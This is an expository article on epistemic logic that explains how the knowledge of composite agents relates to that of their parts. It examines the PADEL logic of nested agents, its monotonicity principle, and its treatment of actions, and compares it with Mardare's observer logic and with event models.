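# Knowledge of Agents Made of Other Agents in Epistemic Logic

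## Knowledge as the inability to tell situations apart

Epistemic logic is the branch of philosophical logic that studies knowledge and belief with formal languages and mathematical models. On its most common account, an agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. An agent is anything to which the logic ascribes knowledge, including people, programs, processes on a network, teams and living cells. Many such agents contain others. A team has members, a computer runs many processes at once, and a cell has compartments that exchange molecules. A logic of knowledge for these cases needs an account of how the knowledge of a whole depends on the knowledge of its parts.

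G. H. von Wright began the modern formal study of epistemic logic in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) interpreted it in terms of possible worlds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), that interpretation has been its foundation ever since. Computer scientists used the idea in the 1980s to reason about networks of machines. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990; first version 1984) defines what single processors and groups of processors know. *How processes learn* (Chandy and Misra, 1985) bases a similar notion on when two runs of a system look the same to a process. *A Dynamic-Epistemic Logic for Mobile Structured Agents* (Yermakova and Baltag, 2012) deals with agents inside other agents. It combines a logic of changing knowledge with a calculus for nested biological compartments,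 and the resulting logic, PADEL, describes agents that communicate, enter one another, exit and merge.

### Worlds, relations and the knowledge clause

A possible world is one complete way the facts under study could be. Two yes-or-no facts give four worlds. For example, suppose a sensor A reads a bit x and a sensor B reads a bit y, with no connection between them. The worlds are then 00, 01, 10 and 11, where the first digit is the value of x and the second is the value of y. Computer scientists usually say "states" where philosophers say "worlds", but the terms are interchangeable here.

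Each agent has an indistinguishability relation, written $\sim_A$ for agent A, that links worlds the agent cannot tell apart. Sensor A reads only x, so $\sim_A$ links 00 with 01, and 10 with 11. Sensor B reads only y, so $\sim_B$ links 00 with 10, and 01 with 11. Each relation also links every world to itself.

Both are equivalence relations, which means they are reflexive (every world is indistinguishable from itself), symmetric (if an agent cannot tell w from v, it cannot tell v from w), and transitive (if it cannot tell w from v and cannot tell v from u, it cannot tell w from u). Such a relation sorts the worlds into separate blocks. Sensor A has the blocks {00, 01} and {10, 11}, so it can tell which block contains the actual world but cannot tell apart the worlds within a block.

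The definition of knowledge follows. Where $K_A p$ stands for "agent A knows that p":

$K_A p$ is true in world w if and only if p is true in every world v such that $w \sim_A v$.

Suppose the actual world is 10. Sensor A cannot tell it from 11, and x is 1 in both, so A knows that x is 1. It does not know that y is 0, because y is 1 in world 11. The clause also applies to facts about knowledge. In world 10 sensor B knows that y is 0, and in world 11 B knows that y is 1, so A knows that B knows the value of y, even though A does not know the value itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* has a model with the same structure, in which Ann and Bob each hold a red or a white card and see only their own.

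What an agent knows also depends on which worlds the model contains. If an engineer builds the surroundings so that x and y can never both be 1, the model no longer contains world 11. In world 10, sensor A now knows that y is 0, although B has sent it no signal and its own reading has not changed. Halpern and Moses make this dependence explicit by identifying a distributed system with the set of all its possible runs, that is, all the ways it could execute. Any guarantee about how the system behaves, such as a bound on message delays, narrows that set and so can add to what the processors know.

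### Four principles and where they come from

Anyone who uses the clause must accept certain general principles, and the relation determines which ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this in detail.

| Principle | Formula | What the relation must be |
|---|---|---|
| Closure under consequence | $K_A(p \rightarrow q) \rightarrow (K_A p \rightarrow K_A q)$ | Any relation will do |
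| Truth | $K_A p \rightarrow p$ | Reflexive |
| Positive introspection | $K_A p \rightarrow K_A K_A p$ | Transitive |
| Negative introspection | $\neg K_A p \rightarrow K_A \neg K_A p$ | Euclidean: if w has links to v and to u, then v has a link to u |

Closure needs no special property, because if p and "p implies q" both hold in every world A cannot rule out, so does q. Truth follows from reflexivity, because the actual world is always among the worlds A cannot rule out, so whatever holds in all of them is true.

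Positive introspection follows from transitivity. Suppose that A knows p in world w. Let v be any world that w links to, and let u be any world that v links to. By transitivity, w also links to u, so p holds in u. Since u was arbitrary, A knows p in v, and since v was arbitrary, A knows in w that it knows p.

Negative introspection is the principle that if A does not know p, then A knows that it does not know p. If A does not know p in w, then p is false in some world u linked from w. Any world v that A cannot tell from w is linked to w by symmetry, and therefore to u by transitivity. So A does not know p in any such v, which means that in w it knows that it does not know p. The same reasoning about links shows that every equivalence relation is Euclidean. Logicians call the system with all four principles S5, and its theorems are exactly the formulas that hold whenever the relation is an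 equivalence relation.

As claims about people, three of the four are open to dispute. Hintikka rejected negative introspection because he denied that the relation is symmetric. On his account, a situation in which someone has learned more is an alternative to her present one, but her present situation is not an alternative once she has learned more. Timothy Williamson has argued that observation is slightly inexact and that positive introspection therefore fails. In one example, someone reading a thermometer cannot distinguish readings one degree apart. At 20 degrees she can exclude everything except 19, 20 and 21, so she knows that it is below 22. At 21 degrees she could not exclude 22, so she would not know this. Since at 20 she cannot exclude 21, she does not know that she knows it is below 22. Positive introspection fails here because the relation is not transitive.

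Closure causes a different problem, called logical omniscience. An agent that satisfies the clause knows every logical truth and every consequence of what it knows. People do not, and Hintikka conceded early in his book that someone may know p without seeing that q follows. Changing the relation's properties does not solve this, because closure holds for all relations.

### Knowledge ascribed from outside

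These objections are much weaker when applied to a sensor, because the theory of distributed systems uses "knows" in a more modest sense. In *What Can Machines Know?*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) describe a system at a given moment by its global state, which consists of the state of the environment and a local state for each component. A component's local state is the part of the global state available to it. A component knows a fact in a global state if the fact is true in all the system's global states in which the component has the same local state.

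On this definition, two situations are indistinguishable to a component when its local state is the same in both. This relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive for any component, so knowledge defined this way satisfies the S5 principles. Fagin and colleagues grant that philosophers have reasons to doubt these principles for human knowledge, but hold that they are not controversial for this notion. Chandy and Misra likewise note that others had questioned negative introspection on philosophical grounds, then prove it in a few lines from the fact that "looks the same to this process" is an equivalence relation.

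Fagin and colleagues call this kind of knowledge external. The designer of the system ascribes it to the component, which need not be able to compute it, report it or answer questions about it. For example, a register that holds the product of two very large primes knows the factors in this sense, because the number has the same factors in every world where the register holds it. The register knows them even though no circuit in it could find them. Ascribing knowledge to a component means saying what its local state guarantees, given how the system works. Logical omniscience is much less of a problem on this reading, and Halpern, Moses and Vardi observe in *Algorithmic Knowledge* that for many kinds of analysis it is not a problem.

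The notion is useful because designers already reason this way. Halpern and Moses give the standard example of a sender that knows its packet has been delivered once an acknowledgement arrives, and can then safely discard its copy. Chandy and Misra give an example of knowledge about knowledge. Five processes p, q, r, s and t stand in a line and pass a single token back and forth between neighbours, starting with p at the left end. When r holds the token, r knows that q knows that p does not hold it. The token can only have reached r through q, and q has not had it back since last passing it to r, so q's own record of events rules out p holding it. The exact definition matters for such arguments. Chandy's later web page *What Agents Know* warns that it can be dangerous to endow software with human capabilities when the terms are ambiguous.

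*Reasoning About Knowledge*, the 1995 textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Vardi and Yoram Moses, treats external knowledge as insufficient wherever an agent has to act on what it knows, since such an agent must be able to compute its knowledge. For the packet, the designer meets this requirement by writing a rule that discards the copy when the acknowledgement arrives, but the register has no comparable rule for factors.

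The information available to an agent can be defined in more than one way. Halpern and Moses do not think that "What does it mean to say that a processor knows a fact?" has a unique correct answer. For some purposes, they suggest, a processor should count as knowing only what appears explicitly in its database. Their own definition gives each processor a view at every moment and requires only that the view depend on what the processor has observed so far. Sensor A's view might contain only its latest reading, or it might contain all its readings to date. A sensor with the fuller view knows more because it can tell more situations apart.

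### What holds after an action

Knowledge changes when agents act, and dynamic epistemic logic adds formulas that describe the change. The formula $[\alpha]p$ means "after action α, p holds". It is true in a situation if p is true in every situation that α can lead to from there. If α cannot take place, there is no such situation and the formula is true by default. To say that α can take place, logicians write $\langle\alpha\rangle\top$, where $\top$ stands for any sentence that is always true.

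Let α be a truthful public announcement by sensor B that y is 0, and let the actual world be 10 again. Both $\neg K_A(y = 0)$ and $[\alpha]K_A(y = 0)$ are true in this world, because A does not know that y is 0 before the announcement but does afterwards. In public announcement logic, which Jan Plaza introduced in 1989, an announcement deletes the worlds in which it is false. Here it deletes 01 and 11, leaving 00 and 10. Sensor A now knows both bits because it can tell the remaining worlds apart. Sensor B still does not know x, since it cannot distinguish them, but it knows that A knows both bits.

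Yermakova and Baltag read the formula the same way but model the change differently. In PADEL an action moves the system from one state to the next, and the logic evaluates formulas on histories, which are the sequences of states and actions leading to the present. Each action pairs one agent's act with a matching act by another, such as sending with receiving or entering with accepting, so an announcement that no one hears changes nobody's knowledge, and a virus cannot enter a cell that does not admit it.

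### Two sensors in one device

Suppose a single device, D, contains both sensors. The sensors' relations do not determine what D knows or which relation represents its knowledge, because devices with the same two sensors can differ in what information from the sensors reaches the rest of the machine.

If the device's local state includes everything in its sensors' local states, then $\sim_D$ links each world only to itself, and D knows both bits in every world, though neither sensor knows both. Logicians call this distributed knowledge, the knowledge that follows from the combined information of all members of a group.

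But the device might instead have a single register of its own, with a wire from sensor A but none from sensor B. If only the register counts as the device's local state, $\sim_D$ is the same as $\sim_A$. The device then knows x but not y, even though one of its parts knows y.

The register might instead store only whether at least one of the bits is 1. The blocks for D are then {00} and {01, 10, 11}. In world 00 the device knows both bits and so knows more than either sensor. In world 10 it knows only that at least one bit is 1, while sensor A knows that x is 1 and sensor B knows that y is 0.

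All three relations are equivalence relations, so the device satisfies every principle of S5 under each of them, and the logic of a single agent gives no reason to prefer one. The choice depends on whether the local states of the sensors belong to the local state of the device simply because the sensors are inside it. Yermakova and Baltag hold that they do, so an agent knows whatever its subagents know. An engineer who can see only the register may well object that, in world 10, a device with the third design knows that x is 1 in a sense that makes no difference to anything its register can control.

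## Subagents, and which states a whole can tell apart

In PADEL, the local state of a whole includes those of its parts because Yermakova and Baltag define states so that every agent has a process that can contain other agents. PADEL takes nested processes from BioAmbients, the calculus of biological compartments it builds on.

### Compartments as agents

A process calculus is a notation for systems whose components run at the same time and interact. Aviv Regev, Luca Cardelli and colleagues developed BioAmbients in the early 2000s as a process calculus for compartments enclosed by membranes, such as the nucleus of a cell. Its basic unit is the ambient, a bounded place that holds running processes and may also hold other ambients. An ambient moves with all its contents, as Altowayan (2015) explains in *Static Analysis for Biological Systems "BioAmbients"*. Movements come in matched pairs that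 PADEL also uses, such as entering and accepting. Each half of a pair is a capability, an action a process is ready to take.

Yermakova and Baltag kept the nesting and the paired capabilities, and turned ambients into agents. Ambients are nameless, and authors label them only to make formulas readable, but every agent in PADEL has a name that it keeps while its process changes. The names matter for knowledge because one can tell whether agent A is in the same condition in two states only if one can find A in both.

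Two other features of BioAmbients have no counterpart in PADEL. *Types for BioAmbients* (Capecchi and Troina, 2010) lists an operator that makes unlimited copies of a process, whereas PADEL has a fixed, finite set of agents. It also lists an operator that makes a name private to one part of the system. Cardelli's *Bioware Languages* uses private names to model a symporter, a molecular channel that carries two proteins into a cell together. The symporter creates a fresh name for each protein it binds, and nothing can interfere with the binding because nothing else has the name.

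### States and the tree of agents

A process in PADEL has one of four forms:

- $\mathbf{0}$, which does nothing;
- the name of an agent;
- $P \mid Q$, two processes side by side;
- a choice $a_1.P_1 + a_2.P_2 + \dots$, where $a.P$ means that capability $a$ is available and that process $P$ starts once the agent has used it.

A state $s$ assigns a process $s(A)$ to every agent A. For example, $s(D) = A \mid B \mid accept.\mathbf{0}$ means that device D directly contains sensors A and B and is ready to accept one newcomer. In general, A is a direct subagent of D in state $s$ if A's name is one of the side-by-side components of $s(D)$. A is a subagent of D, written $A <_s^+ D$, if a chain of one or more direct containments leads from A up to D. The notation $A \le_s^+ D$ also allows A and D to be the same agent.

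A name can also stand behind a capability. If $s(D) = accept.F$, then F is not yet a subagent of D, but it becomes one when D uses the capability. In both cases F "occurs in" the process of D. Two conditions restrict the states:

1. No agent occurs in the processes of two different agents.
2. No agent contains itself, directly or through a chain.

The first condition covers names behind capabilities, so using a capability cannot place an agent in a second container. The paper's introduction and one of its axioms, $\neg(A <^+ A)$, rule out all loops, but the formula for the second condition, read literally, only stops an agent's name from occurring in its own process. It would therefore allow A inside B and B inside A.

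Yermakova and Baltag use the first condition to derive what they call the Tree Property: if C is inside two different agents A and B, then A is inside B or B is inside A. The first condition allows each agent at most one direct container, so only one path leads up from C through successive containers. A and B both contain C, so both lie on this path, and the one further up contains the other.

Under the second condition, no agent contains itself, so the path never returns to an agent it has passed. Because the number of agents is finite, the path must end at an agent that has no container. Every agent therefore belongs to exactly one outermost agent, and containment forms one tree for each outermost agent. The Tree Property alone does not guarantee this, since two agents that each contain the other satisfy it.

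### When two states look the same to a whole

The indistinguishability relation of an agent compares its own process and the processes of all its subagents:

$s \sim_A s'$ if and only if $s(X) = s'(X)$ for every agent $X$ such that $X \le_s^+ A$.

Nothing outside A enters the comparison, so A's container and its neighbours can change without any difference to A.

Equality in PADEL has to treat $P \mid Q$ and $Q \mid P$ as the same process, as BioAmbients does. Otherwise device D could tell apart two states that differ only in whether someone wrote $A \mid B$ or $B \mid A$. Even with this convention, an agent can tell whether its process is $enter.\mathbf{0} \mid exit.\mathbf{0}$ or $enter.exit.\mathbf{0} + exit.enter.\mathbf{0}$, although both allow the same sequences of actions. In effect an agent knows its whole program and the programs of all its parts, including steps that lie far ahead.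 This makes sense for external knowledge, though it would be absurd as a claim about people's awareness of themselves.

The S5 principles hold only if $\sim_A$ is an equivalence relation. Yermakova and Baltag adopt the S5 axioms without separately proving that it is. Symmetry is not obvious, because the definition depends on A's subagents in $s$, and A might have different subagents in $s'$.

In fact it cannot, if $s \sim_A s'$. The process of A is the same in both states, so A has the same direct subagents in both. Each of these is inside A in $s$, so by the definition it also has the same process in both states, and hence the same direct subagents. Repeating the step reaches every agent that is inside A in either state. Both states therefore give the same list of agents to compare, and the three properties follow from the properties of equality:

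- Reflexivity: every process equals itself.
- Symmetry: if $s(X) = s'(X)$ for every agent on the list, then $s'(X) = s(X)$ for every agent on the same list.
- Transitivity: if $s \sim_A s'$ and $s' \sim_A s''$, the list is the same in all three states, and $s(X) = s'(X) = s''(X)$ for every agent on it.

### From the parts to the whole

PADEL defines knowledge on histories. Before any action, a history consists of a single state, and the usual knowledge clause applies to states with the relation $\sim_A$.

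If a whole cannot tell two states apart, neither can any of its parts. Suppose that A is inside C in state $s$, and that C cannot tell $s$ from $s'$. Any agent inside A is also inside C, because containment chains can be joined. So A and everything inside it have the same processes in $s$ and $s'$, which means that A cannot tell them apart.

The states that C cannot exclude are therefore all among the states that A cannot exclude. If A knows φ, then φ is true in all of A's states, hence in all of C's, and C knows φ as well:

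$(A <^+ C \wedge K_A\varphi) \rightarrow K_C\varphi$

Yermakova and Baltag call this principle monotonicity of information. It holds without A sending C a message. In *Learning What Others Know*, Baltag and Smets study a related advantage, epistemic superiority, which agents have to acquire. Their logics can express that one agent or group is epistemically superior to another, and they include actions that bring this about, such as giving someone access to one's information database. In PADEL, every whole has such access to its parts' information from the start.

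The proof of symmetry has a second consequence. If C contains A, then C contains A in every state that C cannot tell from the actual one, so C knows that it contains A:

$A <^+ C \rightarrow K_C(A <^+ C)$

By the same reasoning, if A is not inside C, then C knows that too. A whole also knows when one of its parts is inside another. If A is inside C and C is inside B, then B knows that A is inside C. So in PADEL a whole can't be unsure of its own membership, although in other logics it can.

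A part does not necessarily know what its whole knows. It can even fail to know which whole it is in, because its process contains no reference to that whole.

### An example with five agents

Suppose that a cabinet E contains the device D and a third sensor F, and that D contains sensors A and B as before. The actual state is:

```
E  cabinet
├── D  device
│   ├── A  sensor, x = 1
│   └── B  sensor, y = 0
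└── F  sensor, z = 1
```

There are 16 possible states, because each of the three bits could have been 0 or 1 and F could have been inside D instead of beside it. When F is beside D, $s(E) = D \mid F$ and $s(D) = A \mid B$. When F is inside D, $s(E) = D$ and $s(D) = A \mid B \mid F$. Each sensor's process is a single capability to send its reading, so it differs between 0 and 1. PADEL's own atomic sentences express only which agent is inside which, so the example adds sentences for the three bits.

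| Agent | Processes compared | States it cannot exclude | What it knows about the bits and F's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $s(A)$ | 8 | x is 1 |
| B | $s(B)$ | 8 | y is 0 |
| F | $s(F)$ | 8 | z is 1 |
| D | $s(D), s(A), s(B)$ | 2 | x is 1, y is 0, F is outside D |
| E | all five | 1 | everything |

The converse of monotonicity fails here in two ways. D and its part B know that y is 0, but its other part A does not. D also knows that F is outside it, which neither part knows, because if F were inside, F's name would appear in D's process but the processes of A and B would be the same.

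The two states that D cannot exclude differ only in the value of z. If F were inside D, the definition would include F's process in the comparison, and D would know z. F cannot tell whether it is inside D, because its own process is the same in both cases. So F knows its own reading but does not know whether D knows it. Sensor A, by contrast, is inside D in all 16 states, so it knows that D knows that x is 1.

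F's ignorance depends on which states count as possible. Capecchi and Troina's type system for BioAmbients specifies which kinds of compartment an ambient may stay in. If a rule of this kind bars F from D, the model excludes the eight states with F inside D, and F then knows that it is outside D and that D does not know z.

### A part that keeps a secret

Monotonicity is hard to accept when a part is hiding something. Suppose a company C contains an accountant A and a manager M. The accountant has stolen money in state $s$ but not in state $s'$. The states differ only in the accountant's process, which records what she did and includes no capability to tell anyone.

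Since $s(A) \neq s'(A)$ and A is inside C, the company can tell the two states apart, so in PADEL it knows about the theft. The accountant cannot prevent this, because the definition does not depend on whether she is able or willing to send the information. She can keep the secret from M, from anyone outside the company, and from her own parts if she has any, but not from an agent that contains her. Bringing back the private names of BioAmbients would not help, because they limit which processes can interact, while the definition compares the processes themselves.

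The result is coherent as a statement of external knowledge, a notion that *Dynamic Epistemic Spatial Logic* (Mardare and Priami, 2006) also uses. The company's complete state includes its accountant's state, which determines whether there was a theft. But people usually ask what a company knew in order to decide whether it could have acted, and for that purpose the result is wrong.

A modeller can get the expected answer by asking what the manager M knows. M's process is the same in $s$ and $s'$, so M does not know about the theft. This is the right question if M makes all the company's decisions. But the problem returns if a board of several people makes them. The board is itself an agent with parts, so by monotonicity it knows anything that one member is hiding from the others.

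### A person on two committees

Other cases do not fit into PADEL at all. Suppose P sits on a budget committee G with Q, and on a hiring committee H with R. The natural assignments are $s(G) = P \mid Q$ and $s(H) = P \mid R$, but then P occurs in the processes of two different agents, which the first condition forbids. The Tree Property would require one committee to be inside the other, but Q is not on the hiring committee and R is not on the budget committee.

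One workaround is to split P into two agents, one for each committee. But then the hiring committee's agent may not know what the budget committee's agent hears, though both are the same person. Placing both agents inside a third that stands for the person does not help, since each would again have two direct containers. Another workaround is to leave P outside both committees and let P send them messages. Then neither committee knows what P knows until P tells it, so P's membership has no effect on what the committees know.

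The definition of knowledge works without the ban on shared parts. The proof that $\sim_A$ is an equivalence relation uses only the fact that an agent's process determines its direct subagents, and the proof of monotonicity uses only the fact that containment chains can be joined. Both proofs still work if P is directly inside both G and H. For example, if G contains P and Q, H contains P and R, and P, Q and R each hold one bit, then G knows the bits of P and Q, and H knows the bits of P and R.

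The tree structure comes from the biology and the rules for movement. A molecule cannot be in two separate cells at once, and PADEL's rule for entering takes the mover out of a single container. Allowing an agent to have two containers would require new rules, such as one that settles whether someone who leaves one committee also leaves the other.

Shared members would also make monotonicity harder to defend. Suppose Q tells P something in confidence at a budget committee meeting, and P's process records it. P is also a member of H, the hiring committee, so by monotonicity H knows it too. No committee could then share confidential business with a member who also sits on another committee.

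### Agents as observers of processes

Radu Mardare had already built a logic of knowledge in which agents can share parts. His doctoral thesis, *Logical Analysis of Complex Systems* (Mardare 2006), gives the example of a program that sends enciphered messages. The program, $M \mid E \mid G$, runs a generator M, an encipherer E and a gate G to the communication channel in parallel. An analyst can divide it into $M \mid E$ and $G$, or into $M$ and $E \mid G$. $M \mid E$ and $E \mid G$ share the encipherer, but neither contains the other. Mardare counts all of these as agents and expects the logic to derive relations between their knowledge from how they overlap.

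Mardare (2007), in *Observing Distributed Computation*, treats an agent as an observer of a process. A function $I$ gives the process $I(A)$ that agent A observes, and a composite agent $A' \mid A''$ observes $I(A') \mid I(A'')$. The state of the whole system is itself a process. Agent A is active in a state if that state consists of $I(A)$ running in parallel with some remainder, which may be empty. The knowledge clause is:

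$K_A\varphi$ is true in a state if and only if A is active there and φ is true in every state where A is active.

An observer of $P$ cannot distinguish the states $P$, $P \mid Q$ and $P \mid R$. An inactive agent knows nothing, not even a tautology, so Mardare's axiom of negative introspection applies only to active agents.

Monotonicity holds in this logic too. A′ is active wherever $A' \mid A''$ is, so any φ that is true in every state where A′ is active is also true in every state where the composite is active. An active composite therefore knows whatever A′ knows, and it can know more. Suppose a model has three states, $\mathbf{0}$, $\alpha.\mathbf{0}$ and $\alpha.\mathbf{0} \mid \alpha.\mathbf{0}$, and A observes $\alpha.\mathbf{0}$. In the third state, A knows that at least one copy of the process is running, but only the composite $A \mid A$ knows that there are two.

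The two committees cause no difficulty here. If P, Q and R now stand for the processes of the three members, one committee is the observer of $P \mid Q$ and the other is the observer of $P \mid R$. Both know whatever the observer of P knows. But agents have no identity apart from the processes they observe. In a security example, Mardare needs three agents for Alice, one for each of her successive states. Two people in the same state count as one agent, and $K_A$ does not refer to a particular copy of a process. In the state $P \mid P \mid Q \mid R$ both committees are active, but the logic does not determine whether they share a member or each have their own. PADEL's names would distinguish these two cases, but its tree structure does not allow the committees to share a member.

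As in PADEL, the accountant's theft is not hidden in Mardare's logic, since an observer of the accountant and the manager together knows about it. The principle is easier to accept here because a composite observer is defined as seeing everything its components see, and someone interested in a smaller part of the system can choose an observer of that part. Yermakova and Baltag apply the same principle to things such as cells, whose boundaries exist before anyone asks what the cells know. A membrane around several compartments does not by itself carry information from each of them to the rest of the cell.

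## Participation in actions

In PADEL a whole has its parts' information in every state, and Yermakova and Baltag extend this to actions. When two agents exchange a message, or one enters the other, every agent that contains either of them can identify exactly what happened. Agents that contain neither cannot tell the action from any other in which they have no part.

### Actions in matched pairs

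An action needs two agents with matching capabilities, called its executors. PADEL has four kinds of capability pair. In the table, A uses the first capability in each pair and C uses the second.

| Capabilities | Where A and C must be | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| receive φ, send φ | Anywhere | No agent moves |
| enter, accept | Side by side, directly inside E | A moves into C |
| exit, expel | A directly inside C, and C directly inside E | A moves out of C and is directly inside E |
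| merge+, merge− | Side by side, directly inside E | A takes over C's contents and remaining program; C leaves E with the process $\mathbf{0}$ |

When an executor uses a capability that was one option in a choice, the other options disappear. An agent cannot receive a message or be entered by another agent unless it has the matching capability. However, the container E cannot stop its parts from rearranging themselves. When A enters C, A's name disappears from E's process even though E has used no capability.

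The rule for sending does not require φ to be true. A receiver can conclude φ from the message only if the model has no state in which the sender is ready to send φ while φ is false. The sensors in the cabinet meet this condition because each can send only its actual reading.

### Who takes part

An agent takes part in an action if the action can occur and at least one executor is that agent or is inside it. For an action α with executors A and C, Yermakova and Baltag write this as:

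$B :_s \alpha$ if and only if ($A \le_s^+ B$ or $C \le_s^+ B$) and α can occur in state $s$.

Suppose that E contains A, C and D, and that A contains X:

```
E
├── A
│   └── X
├── C
└── D
```

When C sends a message to A, both take part because they are the executors, and E takes part because it contains them. D takes no part because it contains neither executor. X takes no part either, although it is inside A. For example, if A is a committee and X is one of its members, a letter to the committee does not reach X until the committee passes it on.

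The definition of when two actions look the same has two cases. An agent B cannot tell α from α′ in state $s$ if and only if

- B takes part in α, and α and α′ are the same action; or
- B takes part in neither α nor α′.

A, C and E know the message's sender, receiver and content, since all three are part of the action's identity. D cannot tell this action from a different message between C and A, a message from X to C, or A entering C. In general, an agent's relation puts each action in which the agent takes part into its own block, and all other actions into one large block.

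The definition judges both actions at the same state $s$, but an agent may be comparing an action that happened in $s$ with one that could only have happened in another state $s'$. If α′ cannot occur in $s$, nobody takes part in it there, not even its executors. As written, the definition then implies that A cannot distinguish between a message from C to D and a message that A itself would have received. Judging each action at the state in which it occurs would fix this. The change causes no trouble for states that A cannot tell apart, because A has the same subagents in both.

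Yermakova and Baltag also remark that an agent that takes no part must be a subagent of both executors. This does not follow from their definitions. In the example, D and X take no part, but D is inside neither executor, and X is inside A but not C. By the Tree Property, an agent can be inside both executors only if one executor contains the other. That never happens when agents enter or merge, because the executors are then side by side.

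The mistake affects the proof system, because the axiom for non-participants applies only to agents inside both executors. It therefore doesn't cover D or X in the example, and it covers no agent when the action is entering or merging. The axiom should apply to any agent that is not an executor and does not contain one.

### What a non-participant cannot notice

An action changes nothing inside an agent that takes no part in it. Suppose α leads from $s$ to $s'$ and B takes no part in it. The rules can change only the processes of the executors A and C and, for every pair except sending and receiving, their container E. Neither executor is B or inside B, since B would otherwise take part. E cannot be B or inside B either, because A is inside E and would then be inside B.

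B and all its subagents therefore keep their processes, so B's subtree is unchanged and $s \sim_B s'$. Anything B might still learn comes from counting steps, which B can do because PADEL compares only histories of equal length.

An agent can therefore be moved without noticing. Suppose that, in the example, A enters D. X was inside A and E, and is now inside D as well. But X takes no part in the move, so it cannot tell that it has a new superagent. D does take part, and by monotonicity it now has X's information. C was next to A and cannot tell that A has gone.

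This is a reasonable description of a molecule inside a compartment that enters a cell, but a poor one of passengers in a car that drives onto a ferry, who can look out of the window. To let X notice the move, a modeller has to add a second action in which A or another agent sends X a message about it.

### The container as a party to everything inside it

In the other direction, the definition makes a whole E take part in every action that has at least one executor inside E, at any depth. Sending places no condition on where the agents are, so a company takes part in an employee's private phone call with a friend who has nothing to do with the company. If the accountant who stole money confesses to her sister, the company can distinguish that conversation from every other.

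Monotonicity, the principle that a whole has its parts' information, requires the whole to distinguish any actions that its parts can distinguish. If A could tell two actions apart and its container E could not, A might know afterwards which of them had occurred while E did not.

But "participation" covers both carrying out an action and having information about it, which are usually separate. E does nothing when C sends A a message, so participation in the second sense gives no reason to hold the company responsible for the phone call.

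### Watching without taking part

Dynamic epistemic logic usually specifies observation separately. *Logics for epistemic programs* (Baltag and Moss, 2004) represents uncertainty about actions with an action model, also called an event model, which is a Kripke model whose points are actions instead of states. It consists of a set of actions, a relation for each agent that links actions the agent cannot tell apart, and a precondition for each action, which must be true for the action to occur.

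To update a model of states, one pairs each state $s$ with each action σ whose precondition is true in $s$. The pairs are the new states, and

$(s,\sigma) \sim_A (t,\tau)$ if and only if $s \sim_A t$ and A cannot tell σ from τ.

Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss (2009), in *Epistemic Logic and Information Update*, use an event model to describe a card game. Amina holds clubs, Bao hearts and Chandra spades, and each player sees only their own card. Amina shows her card to Bao while Chandra watches without seeing its face. The event model has three actions: showing clubs, showing hearts and showing spades. Chandra's relation links all three, while Amina and Bao can tell them apart. Each action is possible in the two deals, out of six, where Amina holds the card shown, so the updated model has six states. Bao now knows the whole deal, and Chandra knows that Bao knows it but does not know it herself.

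In a variant, Bao asks Amina to whisper the name of a card she does not have, and she whispers "spades". Each of the three possible whispers is true in four deals, so there are now twelve states. Chandra cannot tell whether Bao has learned anything, because Amina might have whispered "hearts", Bao's own card.

PADEL cannot represent Chandra's position in either story. If Amina sends Bao the message that she has clubs, Chandra takes no part and cannot distinguish the message from any other action between other agents, so she cannot conclude that Bao knows the deal. If she takes part, as an executor or as a container of one, she learns the card. Representing her position requires at least two blocks with several actions each, one for the different cards Amina could show and another for things that happen out of sight, but PADEL allows only one such block.

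PADEL cannot represent secret eavesdropping, for a related reason. An event model can include a private and an overheard version of a message, which the eavesdropper can tell apart but the sender and receiver cannot. In PADEL, an eavesdropper has to be a receiver. A capability to send φ does not specify a recipient, so D could receive a message that C might otherwise have sent to A, but then A would not get it. C could also send the message twice, once to each. In both cases, C takes part and knows that D has the message. *A Logic for Suspicious Players* (Baltag, 2002) had earlier included the interception of private messages among the changes that its logic of epistemic actions was meant to cover.

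Participants can be partly informed too. For example, the recipient of an anonymous letter does not know who sent it. PADEL excludes this case because a participant identifies both executors. *When Are Two Gossips the Same?* (Apt, Grossi and van der Hoek, 2018) describes a subtler case, in which agents exchange secrets by telephone. In one version, callers see what the other person knew before the call, while in another they see only the combined list afterwards. Suppose Ann talks to Carol, Bob talks to Carol, and then Ann talks to Bob. In the first version, Ann sees that Bob already knew her secret, so he must have talked to Carol. In the second, she cannot tell whether he had talked to Carol.

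Apt and his co-authors also distinguish three degrees of privacy towards outsiders. Outsiders may notice who calls whom, notice only that some call takes place, or notice nothing. The middle degree is closest to PADEL. Under this degree, with four agents, an outsider to two calls knows only that some two of the others have exchanged secrets. If the calls were open, she would know which secrets each of them had heard.

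Languages for automated planning make such degrees explicit. *Modelling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning in ASP* (Burigana, Fabiano and colleagues, 2020) calls an agent fully observant if it is aware of an action and its effects, partially observant if it is aware only that the action takes place, and oblivious if it is unaware of the action. Agents are oblivious unless the modeller states otherwise. A participant in PADEL is fully observant, but PADEL has no partially observant agents. A non-participant is not quite oblivious, because it always considers the actual action possible.

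*An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains* (Baral, Gelfond and colleagues, 2015) describes three agents in a room with a coin in a locked box. The first agent has the key and wants to find out which side is up, let the second know that she has found out, and keep this from the third. She distracts the third agent, signals to the second to look, opens the box and peeks. The second agent, who is partially observant, learns that the first knows which side is up, but not which side it is. The third still believes, now falsely, that nobody knows. PADEL cannot represent this belief, since whatever an agent knows is true.

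Distracting and signalling change who will observe later actions. Entering and exiting have a similar effect in PADEL. Once A enters D, D takes part in everything A does until A leaves. But an agent in PADEL can become an observer of another agent's actions only by coming to contain that agent, while the second agent in the room can become one just by looking.

Event models also have a weakness. According to Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss, they contain "no notion of agency", so an announcement has no source unless the modeller writes one into its content. PADEL specifies who acts and derives who observes from the tree, which leaves the modeller fewer choices. The tree also guarantees that a whole can distinguish any actions that its parts can distinguish, whereas in an event model this holds only if the modeller defines the relations that way.

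The tree also helps with uncertainty about who observes what. Nalls and Bjorndahl (2017), in *Endogenizing Epistemic Actions*, object that event models treat what each agent can observe as common knowledge. In their example, Carl announces in French whether a company policy has passed. Bob understands French and Anne does not. The simplest event model has two actions, "passed" and "not passed", which only Bob can tell apart. After the update, Anne knows that Bob knows the answer, although nothing in the example implies that she knows he speaks French. To remove this knowledge, the model needs a third action, in which Bob doesn't understand the announcement. If Anne speaks French as well, the model needs four actions.

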